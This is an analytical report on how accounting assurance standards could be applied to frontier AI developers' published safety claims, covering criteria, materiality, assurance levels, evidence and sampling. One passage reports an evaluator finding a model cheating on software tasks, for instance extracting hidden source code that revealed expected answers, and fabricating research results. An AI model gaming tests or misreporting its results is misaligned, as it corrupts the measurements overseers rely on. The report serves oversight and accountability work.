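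Anthropic could in principle have received one clean opinion for the months before 24 February and another for the months after it, and the two opinions would have covered quite different promises. The later opinion would not have been weaker in every respect, because the risk reports gave an assurer new things to examine. But someone who relied on the first opinion because of the commitment to acceptable risk could not rely on the second for the same reason. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the earlier policy, note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the change, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they revised their policies.

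Anthropic then issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between 2 April and 26 May, and version 3.4 on 8 July. An engagement on Anthropic covering the same eight months as claim C would have had to deal with five versions, from 2.2 to 3.3. Most of the later changes were small, but some affected the threshold for automated AI research. The wording in version 3.0 could mean a doubling of either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate would not cross the threshold, even if progress were much faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A practitioner working in March would have had no reliable way to tell whether a borderline model had crossed it.

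### Whether the opinion is circular

A critic could dismiss such an engagement as circular because the developer writes the rules, declares that it followed them and pays someone to confirm this. Worse, the developer can change any rule it finds inconvenient.

A developer can fail against criteria it wrote itself, so the opinion is not strictly circular. If a company publishes a rule that it will test its models every three months, whether it does so is a question of fact. Anthropic's own review in 2024 found several places where it had fallen short of its rules. Disclosed criteria can also have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

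Accountants also report on compliance with private rules in other settings. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* gives the example of assuring a bank that a company complies with its loan covenants. The bank had a say in those covenants and could have refused to lend if they were too lax, whereas the people a dangerous model might harm have no say in the developer's framework. The IAASB prefers criteria that the intended users helped to choose, and a developer could partly fix this problem by letting insurers, business customers or a regulator negotiate the requirements.

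When developers write their own criteria, the disclosed criteria constrain them only as much as the rules are strict. Two developers could both receive clean opinions even though one had promised far more than the other. Developers also have an incentive to be vague, since every precise rule gives them another way to end up with a qualified opinion or, in California, a fine. An assurer can counter this incentive by refusing vague criteria, because a developer that wants an opinion then has to write precise rules. But those rules can still be lax, since a promise to retest a classifier every ten years is as easy to check as a promise to retest it every month.

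Criteria set by an outside body would answer the objection more fully. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. But it also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. An outside body would face the same difficulty.

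## How material errors in a safety report are judged

Even with a clear claim and suitable criteria, an assurer may find that a published figure is slightly wrong. Suppose the assurer re-scores M-4's 40 cyber tasks and finds that the model solved 14, not the 12 the developer reported. The developer would normally correct the report. If it refuses, the assurer must decide whether the error is serious enough to affect the opinion.

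The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000 treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence decisions that the intended users make on the basis of the information. The assurer therefore cannot judge an error by its size without knowing how readers will use the figure. For example, a score that is wrong by two tasks is material if the correct score would have led a regulator to stop the release, but not if everyone would have acted the same way.

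A developer cannot get a less strict materiality test by asking for limited assurance, because readers need the same information at either level of assurance. The assurer may assume that readers know the subject reasonably well, study the report with reasonable care and understand the uncertainties in the measurement. This assumption is safer for an emissions statement than for a safety report, whose main finding may reach many people who never open the document.

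### How a financial auditor sets a figure

Auditors of financial statements apply almost the same test, although the auditing standard issued by the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, refers to users' "economic decisions". They usually turn the test into a sum of money by taking a percentage of a chosen benchmark. Five per cent of profit before tax is so common that Ciferi, in a guide for auditors, urges them to document reasons for choosing it other than custom. For a company with a profit before tax of $200 million, five per cent gives a materiality of $10 million.

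An auditor who looked only for single errors of $10 million or more could miss three errors of $4 million each, which together exceed that amount. So the auditor also sets a lower limit, called performance materiality, to allow for small errors that add up and errors that nobody finds. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) suggests that this limit might be 65% of materiality for a company with many sites and a history of errors, and 85% for one with few sites and a clean record.

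The guide gives an example in which materiality for a company's total waste is 5,000 units. The working limit is 3,000 units at each of the two riskier sites and 4,000 at each of the other two. The practitioner finds errors of 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units at three sites and none at the fourth. Each error is below its site's limit, but together they come to 5,579 units, so the company's total is materially misstated.

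The materiality figure is only a starting point, because smaller errors can be material for qualitative reasons. Under ISAE 3000, the qualitative factors include whether the error was deliberate, whether it affects compliance with a law and whether the result departs from a known threshold.

A safety report has no single total, like profit, against which to measure errors. It gives tasks solved, requests blocked, hours of downtime and numbers of incidents, and these are in different units, so nobody can add two wrongly scored tasks to six hours of unreported downtime. Percentages also work badly on small counts. For M-4, 5% of the reported score is 0.6 of a task, which would make every scoring error material, while 5% of the 40 tasks is two tasks. Neither figure depends on the threshold of 20.

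### Setting materiality one disclosure at a time

Sustainability reports have the same problem. Under the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised) to Sustainability* (2021), a practitioner may set separate percentage thresholds for energy consumed, land restored and hours of community work instead of using a single figure. Readers may tolerate a larger error about ordinary waste than about radioactive waste, so there may be no reasonable basis for adding the two errors together.

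ISSA 5000, the newer sustainability standard, takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to acts.co.za's *IAASB Issues Materiality FAQs for ISSA 5000* (2026). Practitioners using it "determine" materiality for quantitative disclosures by setting a numerical limit, but only "consider" it for qualitative disclosures, by thinking through what could mislead a reader. They may group similar disclosures so they do not need a separate limit for every number. The IAASB wrote the standard for sustainability information, so the assurer of a safety report would be borrowing its method.

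For claim A, that assurer might set the limit at eight tasks, because an error of eight would bring the score to the threshold. For the narrower version of claim B, suppose the developer reports that its classifier blocked 497 of the 500 disallowed requests in one month's test. The claim requires 495, so an error of three would make it false. Claim C has no such number, so if the developer met 13 of its 14 requirements, the assurer has to judge how important the missed one was. Failing to test M-4 before release would matter far more than publishing a change log a week late.

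Performance materiality would be of little use for claim A, because an assurer can re-score all 40 tasks, leaving none untested. It would matter more for the classifier's operation. If the classifier runs separately in six regions and the assurer tests each region's logs in isolation, six short interruptions could each look harmless but together exceed the limit for the whole service.

### A true score of 14, 19 or 21

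If the true score is 14, the developer has understated M-4's result by two tasks. The model is still six tasks short of the threshold, and most readers would probably make the same decision with either score. The error could still be material if the previous model had scored 13 and the safety report drew attention to the fall to 12, because the correct figure would show a rise. The IAASB's 2021 guidance lists a reversed trend among the signs that an error is material.

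With a true score of 19, the developer can still truthfully say that M-4 is below the threshold. But the margin has shrunk from eight tasks to one, and anyone who treated it as a buffer has been misled. If M-4 always repeats its successes and, as assumed earlier, has a 10% chance at each of 14 failed tasks, a second run would reach 20 about 0.15% of the time with a true score of 14, and about 77% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁴) with a true score of 19. The error is probably material unless the intended users care only about whether this one run fell below the threshold. ISAE 3000 similarly warns that if the criteria allow a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%, a practitioner giving limited assurance may need to do more work.

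If the true score is 21, the error is clearly material because it reverses the developer's conclusion. The IAASB's 2021 guidance gives the example of a company that reports customer satisfaction of 77% against a target of 75%, but has overstated it by three points. That error is likely to be material because the company actually missed its target. If the target had been 90%, the same error might not be material, since the company never claimed to have reached it. Similarly, an error of two tasks is probably immaterial if correcting it moves the score from 12 to 14, but would be material if it moves the score from 19 to 21.

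### Omissions, changed settings and one-sided errors

The size of an omission can be a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the developer's list of interruptions to its classifier omits a six-hour outage, about 0.14% of the period from January to June. If someone used those hours to get M-4's help with an attack that harmed people, readers would want to know about the outage. The IAASB similarly says that even a single death at a mine in a year would likely be material, so a percentage limit may be inappropriate.

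An undisclosed change of test settings is harder to judge because nobody knows the size of the error. Suppose Annex 1 lists a debugging tool among those M-4 could use, but the developer removed it halfway through the tests. M-4 solved 12 tasks in the tests as run, but it might have solved a different number with the tool available throughout. The assurer could ask for a rerun with the tool. If M-4 then solves 13 tasks, the change probably does not affect any decision about the threshold, although it might still make a comparison with an earlier model unreliable. If a rerun is impossible, the assurer may have to qualify the opinion for lack of evidence about the effect.

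Small errors are more of a concern when they all favour the developer. For example, the scoring script might reject two correct solutions because of their format and miss another two because of a bug. A server crash might cut off three attempts that M-4 completes when the assurer reruns them, and an employee might strike out two solutions that the criteria allowed. Correcting any one of these errors would leave M-4's score well below 20, but correcting all of them would raise it from 12 to 21.

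ISAE 3000 requires the assurer to keep a running list of uncorrected misstatements, except those that are "clearly trivial". The direction of the errors also matters. If each error were equally likely to raise or lower the score, four errors would all favour the developer by chance one time in 16, and ten would do so about one time in 1,000. The assurer would respond to such a pattern by looking for a cause, such as a faulty script or pressure on staff to keep the score down. Another warning sign in the IAASB's guidance is a developer's reluctance to correct errors for reasons other than thinking them immaterial.

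The assurer can add these nine tasks together because they all belong to one score. Suppose the developer called a two-day outage "brief", drew its graph of cyber scores on a scale that flattened the latest rise, and put its worst test result in an appendix. These problems can't be added up, but the assurer may still find that the report as a whole is misstated because its overall message is biased. The assurer can make that judgement only if the engagement covers the whole report, because an engagement on claim A alone considers materiality only for claim A.

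### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

For some measurements, more than one figure is defensible. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same type of test setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

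| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three estimates and said that it considered none of them robust.

If a developer reported only the 11.3 hours, the figure would be correct under criteria that count cheating as failure. Criteria that do not mention cheating would be unreliable, because two practitioners applying them could reach figures that differ by a factor of about 24.

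A correct figure can still mislead if the developer leaves out what readers need to interpret it. The IAASB distinguishes uncertainty that is inherent in a measurement from uncertainty that comes from applying the criteria badly. A company whose emissions figure is accurate only to within 5% may have reported precisely enough, provided it discloses the margin. A company that estimates its staff's flight distances when the criteria call for actual distances may have made a misstatement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects inherent uncertainty, so the developer should disclose it. But disclosing the interval would not be enough, because the estimates under the other two scoring rules fall outside it.

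Reporting only the 11.3 hours would probably be a material misstatement by omission for most readers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure above 270 hours would suggest something quite different to anyone choosing between models or deciding how closely to supervise one. A general warning about cheating would not correct the omission. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, but readers could not work out from that how far a score might move. The developer could fix the omission in a few sentences that give the scoring rule, the other two estimates and METR's doubts about all three.

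Reporting the single figure can be defended when a claim does not depend on it. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. If a developer used the same evidence to claim only that its model was below that threshold, the missing estimates might not change a customer's decision. A regulator would probably still want to know that the main measurement had failed.

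### Whose decisions count

A bank that wants M-4 to write code may not care whether the model solved 12 cyber tasks or 19. An investor might care if crossing the threshold would delay the release. A regulator would care about the threshold and probably about the margin. The people most exposed to the risk, such as patients in a hospital that criminals attack with M-4's help, may never have heard of the report.

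Under ISAE 3000, the assurer considers the common needs of the intended users as a group and ordinarily ignores the particular needs of individual users. When the criteria require the company to consider sub-groups with different needs, the IAASB says the assurer may need to use the limit of the group that tolerates the least error. In an example from the ISSA 5000 guide, a facility's investors and lenders care about closure, which regulators would consider only after ten health and safety incidents. People in the neighbouring community, where most of the workers live, say two incidents would affect whether they take a job there or go on strike, so the assurer sets materiality at two incidents.

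In that example, the reporting rules require "double materiality", which covers the company's finances and its effects on people and the environment. A developer's own safety framework does not have to require anything similar. If the developer and the assurer name only business customers as the intended users, the assurer could properly treat a true score of 19 as immaterial.

Naming the public as well would not entirely solve this, because materiality depends on the decisions that users make. Unlike the workers in the IAASB's example, who can refuse a job, people at risk from an engineered pandemic cannot opt out. The public can press politicians to act, but it does not decide whether to release a model. It is probably better to name a regulator as an intended user and set the materiality limits by what it needs to know, since it can act for people who cannot protect themselves. The assurer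 should also state in its report which users it had in mind, or readers will not know how large an error it was prepared to accept.

### Whether every error is material

Some would argue that even the smallest error matters when the possible harm is catastrophic. If an event would kill a million people, raising its probability by one in 100,000 adds ten expected deaths. A company that treats one death in a mine as material could hardly treat that increase as immaterial.

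An error in a safety report rarely corresponds to a known change in probability. Nobody can say how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if M-4 solved 13 tasks rather than 12, and correcting the count would be unlikely to change anyone's decision. An error of one task matters a great deal at 19 tasks, but there it is already material under the ordinary test.

Zero tolerance would also make opinions less useful. Suppose a safety report contains 200 figures and each has an independent 1% chance of a minor error. About 87% of such reports would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If developers left the errors uncorrected, most reports would receive a modified opinion, and readers could not easily tell whether the reason was a misprinted date or a crossed threshold. The assurer would have to check every item, because checking a sample cannot show that the rest are free of errors. Developers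 would also have a reason to publish fewer figures.

A narrower rule makes more sense. The assurer could treat any error as material if it hides a crossed threshold, an incident that seriously harmed someone or a deliberate falsehood, and set strict limits on errors in scores close to a threshold. Other small errors could still go on the running list without affecting the opinion by themselves.

### "Materially false or misleading" in California

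California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses similar language for a different purpose. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

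The section does not define "materially" or specify whose decisions count. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the word "material" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but there it describes the risk and the model's contribution to the harm, which does not help determine how wrong a statement has to be. A court could apply the accountants' test, but the section does not require it to.

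The law also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments that weakened the bill. ISAE 3000 has no such exception. If the developer reported M-4's score as 12 instead of 21 because of a bug that a careful engineer could have missed, the assurer has found a material misstatement, but the developer may well have stayed within the law. If the developer kept publishing the score of 12 after the assurer pointed out the bug, it would struggle to show good faith.

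The law is broader in other respects. The assurer's conclusion covers only the information in the engagement, but the ban could also apply to a blog post or an interview. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, argues that this gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers cannot stay silent, because the law requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but they could use vaguer words.

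## Limited and reasonable assurance

Once the assurer knows how large an error must be to matter, it has to agree with the developer how thoroughly to look for such errors. An afternoon of questions to M-4's engineers will miss errors that a month of testing would find. ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance, which differ in the risk the assurer accepts, the work it does and the wording of its conclusion.

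### What each level means

In ISAE 3000, the IAASB defines limited and reasonable assurance by engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. It excludes the risk that the practitioner wrongly rejects an accurate safety report.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make engagement risk acceptably low and then gives an opinion. For the first part of claim B, it might read:

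> In our opinion, the developer's statement that classifier version 3 screened every request to M-4 from 1 January to 30 June 2026, apart from the interruptions listed in Annex 2, is fairly stated in all material respects.

For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether it came across a reason to think the statement is wrong:

> Based on the procedures we performed and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement is materially misstated.

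Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because practitioners test selectively, most evidence is persuasive without being conclusive, and staff can get around controls. Limited assurance covers a wide range. At the bottom, the work is just enough to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". At the top, it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Two developers could therefore both advertise limited assurance even though one assurer did several times as much work as the other. (The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose also use the term "limited assurance", but in a different sense.)

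In the American standards, an examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. The wording of a review differs slightly from the international version. According to the AICPA's 2018 guide *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements*, the accountant reports whether they are aware of any material modifications the company should make to the information. According to *Review Engagements*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the report must also state that a review is substantially less in scope than an examination and that the accountant expresses no opinion.

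If no law or contract sets the type of engagement, the choice generally depends on whoever commissions the work and on what the intended users need to know, according to a comment letter from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022). The developer would usually commission a voluntary engagement on a safety report.

### The risk model

Auditors often explain the difference between the levels with a simple model:

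**engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before anyone at the developer checks the work. Control risk is the chance that the developer's checks fail to prevent or correct such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the assurer misses it. The assurer can estimate the first two but can directly change only detection risk, by doing more or better work. The standards prescribe no percentages for either level of assurance, so the figures below are invented.

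Suppose an assurer puts inherent risk at 80%, because the evaluation is new and staff were working to a deadline, and control risk at 50%. The chance that the published claim is materially wrong is 80% × 50% = 40%. To reduce engagement risk to 5%, the assurer must keep detection risk to 12.5% (5% ÷ 40%), so its work must catch seven errors in eight. If it accepts an engagement risk of 30%, detection risk can be 75%, and its work has to catch only one error in four.

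A reader who sees a clean conclusion wants to know how likely the claim still is to be wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar claims, 600 are right and 400 are wrong, and the assurer never rejects a correct claim.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement risk accepted | 5% | 30% |
| Detection risk allowed | 12.5% | 75% |
| Wrong claims caught | 350 | 100 |
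| Wrong claims that pass | 50 | 300 |
| Share of clean conclusions on wrong claims | 7.7% (50 of 650) | 33.3% (300 of 900) |

In this example, limited assurance reduces the chance that the claim is wrong from 40% to 33%, and it is debatable whether that reduction is "clearly more than inconsequential". With an engagement risk of 10%, towards the upper end of the range, the chance would fall to about 14%. A reader who sees only the words "limited assurance" can't tell which reduction applies.

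The developer's own checks greatly affect how much detection risk the assurer can accept. If nobody at the developer re-scores evaluations, control risk rises to 1, and the assurer's detection risk has to fall to 6.25% to keep engagement risk at 5%. This could make reasonable assurance expensive at a company with weak record-keeping.

The model shouldn't be taken too literally. If inherent risk were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the chance of a material error would already be 30%, and the model would imply that an assurer aiming for 30% didn't need to do any work. That isn't allowed under ISAE 3000, which requires the practitioner to obtain a meaningful level of assurance from evidence. There is also no long record of errors in safety reports from which to estimate the first two risks.

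### The work on claims B and C

For limited assurance, the practitioner has to learn enough to identify where a material misstatement is likely to arise, and then design procedures for those areas. In practice, these procedures mostly involve asking questions and analysing figures. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner assesses the risks of misstatement and responds to each. This usually involves testing controls and reperformance, in which the practitioner repeats some of the developer's own work.

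| Claim | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| B: the classifier screened every request, apart from listed interruptions | Ask engineers how screening can fail. Compare the number of requests M-4 answered with the number screened. Read incident tickets for outages missing from Annex 2. | Test whether the outage alarm worked and who could switch the classifier off. Trace requests from billing records to the screening log. |
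| B: the classifier blocked at least 99% of test set 7 each month | Compare the six monthly results and ask about unusual changes. | Rerun version 3 on the 500 requests and compare the result with the published figures. |
| C: the developer met requirements 1 to 14 | Ask staff how they met each requirement. Read the safety board's minutes and look for missing test reports. | Inspect the original records for each requirement. Test whether the release system blocks a launch that the safety board has not approved. Repeat one of the required tests. |

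The levels differ most in the work they require on controls. For limited assurance, the practitioner only has to consider the process the developer used to prepare the information. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm, by doing more than asking staff, that the developer put them in place. It must also test whether the controls worked if it plans to rely on them, or if no other procedure would provide enough evidence. The second condition probably applies to the claim that the classifier screened every request, because the practitioner can't go back and watch six months of traffic.

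Even in a limited assurance engagement, the assurer must follow up suspicious results. Suppose M-4 answered 90 million requests in June, evenly spread over the month's 720 hours, and the screening log contains 88 million. The missing two million correspond to 16 hours of traffic, but Annex 2 lists only a four-hour interruption. The assurer must then investigate until it can conclude either that the gap is unlikely to make the claim materially wrong or that it does make the claim materially wrong.

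An assurer giving limited assurance could still miss a simpler problem. If requests that bypass the classifier also bypass the system that counts them, the two totals will match. Tracing requests from billing records would reveal the gap. Completeness therefore matters for a developer's screening log, but according to the Journal of Accountancy, proposed American rules for reviews would not require the accountant to obtain evidence that the information it uses is accurate and complete.

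Even in a review, the accountant must do more than ask questions. The accountant normally adds analytical procedures, such as comparing the two totals above, but must use other procedures if the subject is not financial or numerical. This applies to most of claim C, because minutes and approvals do not provide totals to compare.

### Agreed-upon procedures

Agreed-upon procedures provide neither limited nor reasonable assurance. The practitioner reports findings without a conclusion, so readers have to judge for themselves what the findings mean.

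For M-4, an insurer and the developer might agree that the practitioner will compare Annex 2 with the incident tickets and rerun the classifier on June's 500 disallowed requests. The practitioner might report that the tickets show a six-hour outage on 14 April that is missing from the annex, and that the classifier blocked 496 of the requests. The practitioner would not say whether the outage is material or whether the classifier is good enough.

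This arrangement could be useful to an insurer with its own engineers, who would see the results instead of a one-sentence conclusion. But the findings depend on the choice of steps. The practitioner has no duty to compare the screening log with billing records unless someone asks it to. An assurer giving limited assurance, however, must choose procedures that address the likely errors and follow up any errors it suspects. A member of the public who sees an accounting firm's name on the report may not notice the difference.

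### Whether American accountants may review these claims

A developer looking for a cheaper engagement in the United States may be unable to get a review of some of its most important claims. The PCAOB's archived AT Section 601 bars practitioners from accepting a review of an organisation's compliance with specified requirements, or of its internal control over compliance. Its archived AT Section 501 bars reviews of the effectiveness of internal control but allows examinations and agreed-upon procedures. AT-C 210, the AICPA's current section on reviews, appears to keep both restrictions, although a developer's accountant would need to confirm how they apply to AI safeguards. The restrictions probably exist because a review's questions and comparisons of figures reveal little about whether a control worked or whether a company obeyed a rule.

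If so, the restrictions affect the example claims differently:

- Claim A concerns a test score, so an accountant could probably review it.
- The first part of claim B is harder to classify. A misuse classifier looks like a control, but the claim that it screened every request could also count as an operating statistic. The narrower claim about test set 7 is closer to a test score.
- Claim C is about compliance. A voluntary framework is not a law, but California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes it harder to argue that a review of claim C isn't a review of legal compliance.

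For claim C, an American developer would probably have to choose between an examination and agreed-upon procedures. ISAE 3000 has no equivalent list of subjects barred from limited assurance, so a practitioner working only under that standard could accept a limited assurance engagement on claim C if they expected to obtain meaningful assurance. This difference could encourage developers to seek out the more permissive standard.

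The AICPA's exposure drafts of February and March 2026 do not appear to remove these restrictions. The February draft would replace the general section and the sections on assertion-based examinations and reviews. The AICPA expects to adopt it in 2027, according to *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* (Bramwell, 2026). The March draft would make matching changes to other sections, including the one on compliance attestation, but add no new requirements to them. The articles by AICPA staff in the Journal of Accountancy explain the main changes to reviews but do not mention allowing reviews of more subjects.

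Those changes would still matter for claims that accountants can review. The February draft replaces the term "review evidence" with "evidence", because a review needs the same kind of evidence as an examination, but less of it. The accounting firm RSM agreed in its reply, submitted on the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). The draft would also let an accountant qualify a review conclusion when some evidence is unavailable. If a developer had lost its classifier logs for one week in April, for example, the accountant could exclude that week from an otherwise clean conclusion. If the possible errors were both material and pervasive, the accountant should withdraw where practicable.

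### Whether to start with limited assurance

The main argument for starting with limited assurance is cost. Few people can test frontier models, and a full examination would occupy many of them on a handful of claims. Suppose a budget covers either ten examinations or, at a fifth of the price each, 50 reviews. With the risks assumed earlier, the examinations would catch 3.5 material errors on average and the reviews would catch five. Under those assumptions, reviews catch more errors for the same money if each costs less than two-sevenths (about 29%) as much as an examination.

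Early engagements would also show developers which records they need to keep. A developer without reliable controls that attempted reasonable assurance might receive only a disclaimer, and would then have little reason to publish the result or try again.

But those 50 reviews would also result in clean conclusions on 15 materially wrong claims on average, compared with 0.5 for the ten examinations. A false claim with an assurer's name attached may do more harm than one that readers know nobody has checked. "Nothing has come to our attention" accurately describes limited work, but a developer can shorten it to "independently assured" in a press release. Experiments have tested whether readers notice the difference between the levels, but even readers who do may not know how much less work the assurer did for limited assurance.

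Making limited assurance more demanding would not necessarily solve this. The AICPA's draft section on reviews of sustainability information requires more than questions and analysis, and GAO (2026) objects that readers may think such a review gives more assurance than other reviews. GAO would instead require an examination whenever a review would be too weak. It also doubts that readers would understand the phrases the AICPA proposed to distinguish the two types of sustainability report. GAO's position is hard to dismiss for AI, because a stricter review might give better evidence about a model but would still have the same name as much lighter work.

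Limited assurance can also take considerable effort. In 2025, the IAASB published separate extracts from its sustainability standard for each level, both about 193 pages long, according to acts.co.za's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

Sustainability reporting also shows that a planned move from limited to reasonable assurance may never happen. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required companies to obtain limited assurance and planned a later move to reasonable assurance, with standards due by October 2028 if the European Commission found the move feasible. In February 2025, the Commission proposed abandoning the move to spare companies the extra cost, and EU lawmakers later dropped it.

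The EU's rules covered thousands of companies, many of which had little experience of sustainability reporting. There are only a few frontier developers, and the largest could easily afford examinations, so cost is a weaker excuse for them to stop at limited assurance. The shortage of qualified assurers is a better excuse. Whichever reason it gives, a developer that promises to move to reasonable assurance "when the field matures" can postpone the move indefinitely.

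Developers can choose different levels of assurance for different claims. Under the AICPA's 2018 guide, an accountant can review a whole sustainability report while examining selected figures within it. For M-4, the assurer could examine claim A, where it can re-score all 40 tasks, and review other numerical claims that would cost much more to examine. The AICPA also says that an accountant that has already examined a figure in another engagement should not report on the same figure at the lower level, though it may later examine a figure that it has only reviewed. As with criteria, a subject that is unsuitable for an examination is also unsuitable for a review, so asking for less assurance would not make a claim that M-4 is "safe" acceptable.

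## Evidence about models, safeguards and company conduct

At either level of assurance, the assurer needs what ISAE 3000 calls sufficient appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant to the claim and reliable. The assurer needs more evidence when a claim is more likely to be wrong, but more of it may not make up for poor quality. For example, six months of complete screening logs would not help the assurer decide whether M-4 can plan a cyberattack.

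The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000 gives rules of thumb for the reliability of evidence. Evidence is usually more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the assurer observes it directly instead of being told about it, or if it was recorded at the time instead of recalled later. Internal records are more reliable if the controls over them work. These rules have exceptions, since an outside source may be ignorant or biased. Agreement between different kinds of evidence gives more assurance than any single item, and if two sources conflict, the assurer has to find out why.

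### Logs, tests, settings and interviews

For claim A, the main evidence is the log of the November test. The assurer can re-score the saved answers, but it also needs to know whether anyone could have edited the log or deleted a run. It can check the log against records of computing use. If those records show three runs of suite 2.3 that week and the log contains only one, the assurer should ask what happened to the other two.

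The assurer can also repeat the test, which gives it direct evidence, but only about how the model performs now. Similarly, inspecting the live service's settings shows which classifier is running, how strict it is and which customers are exempt, but only at the time of the inspection.

Claim C depends more on records of decisions. The assurer could compare when the safety board approved M-4 with when the release system made it available. If the minutes are dated 24 November but the file was created on 10 December, the minutes may have been reconstructed later.

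Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, but they can show the assurer where to look. An engineer might mention that one large customer's traffic skips the classifier, and the assurer could then check this against the settings and billing records.

### Experts and internal auditors

Few accountants can judge whether a biological-weapons test measures anything useful, so the assurer will often need an expert. ISAE 3000 requires four things of an assurer that uses one:

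1. It evaluates the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. For an outside expert, it must ask about interests and relationships that could threaten objectivity.
2. It learns enough about the expert's field to set the work and judge the result.
3. It agrees the nature, scope and objectives of the work with the expert.
4. It evaluates whether the work is adequate, including the findings, the assumptions and methods, and any important source data.

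If a virologist reports that M-4 gives novices no serious help, the assurer should ask which version the virologist tested, how hard the testers tried and whether the developer chose the data. The assurer remains responsible for the conclusion, and its report must not imply that using an expert reduces that responsibility.

In January 2026, the IAASB (2026) tightened the rules on using experts in four standards, including ISAE 3000. For assurance engagements, the changes apply to work beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The amended standards for financial audits and reviews forbid using an expert who lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or whose objectivity faces a threat that cannot be reduced to an acceptable level. The same prohibition presumably applies under ISAE 3000, since the amendments come from the same project. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the best-qualified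 people in AI own shares in a frontier developer, so the prohibition could be hard to comply with. An expert who helped design M-4's evaluation would probably also be unsuitable.

The developer may have hired its own experts, such as a laboratory that ran the biology test. The assurer may use their work, but it has to assess their competence and objectivity, understand what they did and decide whether the work is appropriate as evidence. The more important the work is, the more thorough these checks have to be.

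Internal auditors can provide evidence that an outside assurer cannot gather, because they may have watched the company's controls operate before the assurer was hired. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that internal auditors at AI developers report directly to the board. These auditors could examine models, the systems around them and the company's governance. Before using their work, the assurer has to consider whether their position protects their objectivity, whether they are competent and systematic, and whether the work suits the engagement. An internal audit team that reports to the head of product, for example, would have little protection for its objectivity.

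### The block rate as a sampling problem

Claim B originally stated that the developer's classifier blocked at least 99% of disallowed requests, but the developer narrowed it to cover only a fixed test set. To examine the original claim, an assurer would need a random sample of disallowed requests.

Let *p* be the claimed block rate and *n* the number of requests in the sample. If the classifier's true rate is exactly *p*, and each request is an independent draw, the chance of seeing no misses is *p*ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the assurer chooses *n* so that this chance is at most 5%:

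**pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p**

For a 99% block rate, this gives 298.07, which rounds up to the 299 requests mentioned earlier. If the assurer is prepared to accept one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

**pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05**

The smallest sample that satisfies this is 473. Further misses add further terms.

| Claimed block rate | Misses in the sample | Disallowed requests needed |
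|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 299 |
| 99% | 1 | 473 |
| 99% | 3 | 773 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 29,956 |

Here, 95% confidence means that a classifier with a true rate below 99% would pass less than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The table also shows how much the developer gave up by narrowing its claim. Even if the 500 requests in test set 7 had been a random sample of real requests, the three misses in one month's test would have been too many to support a 99% rate in general, because a classifier with a true rate of exactly 99% would miss three or fewer about 26% of the time.

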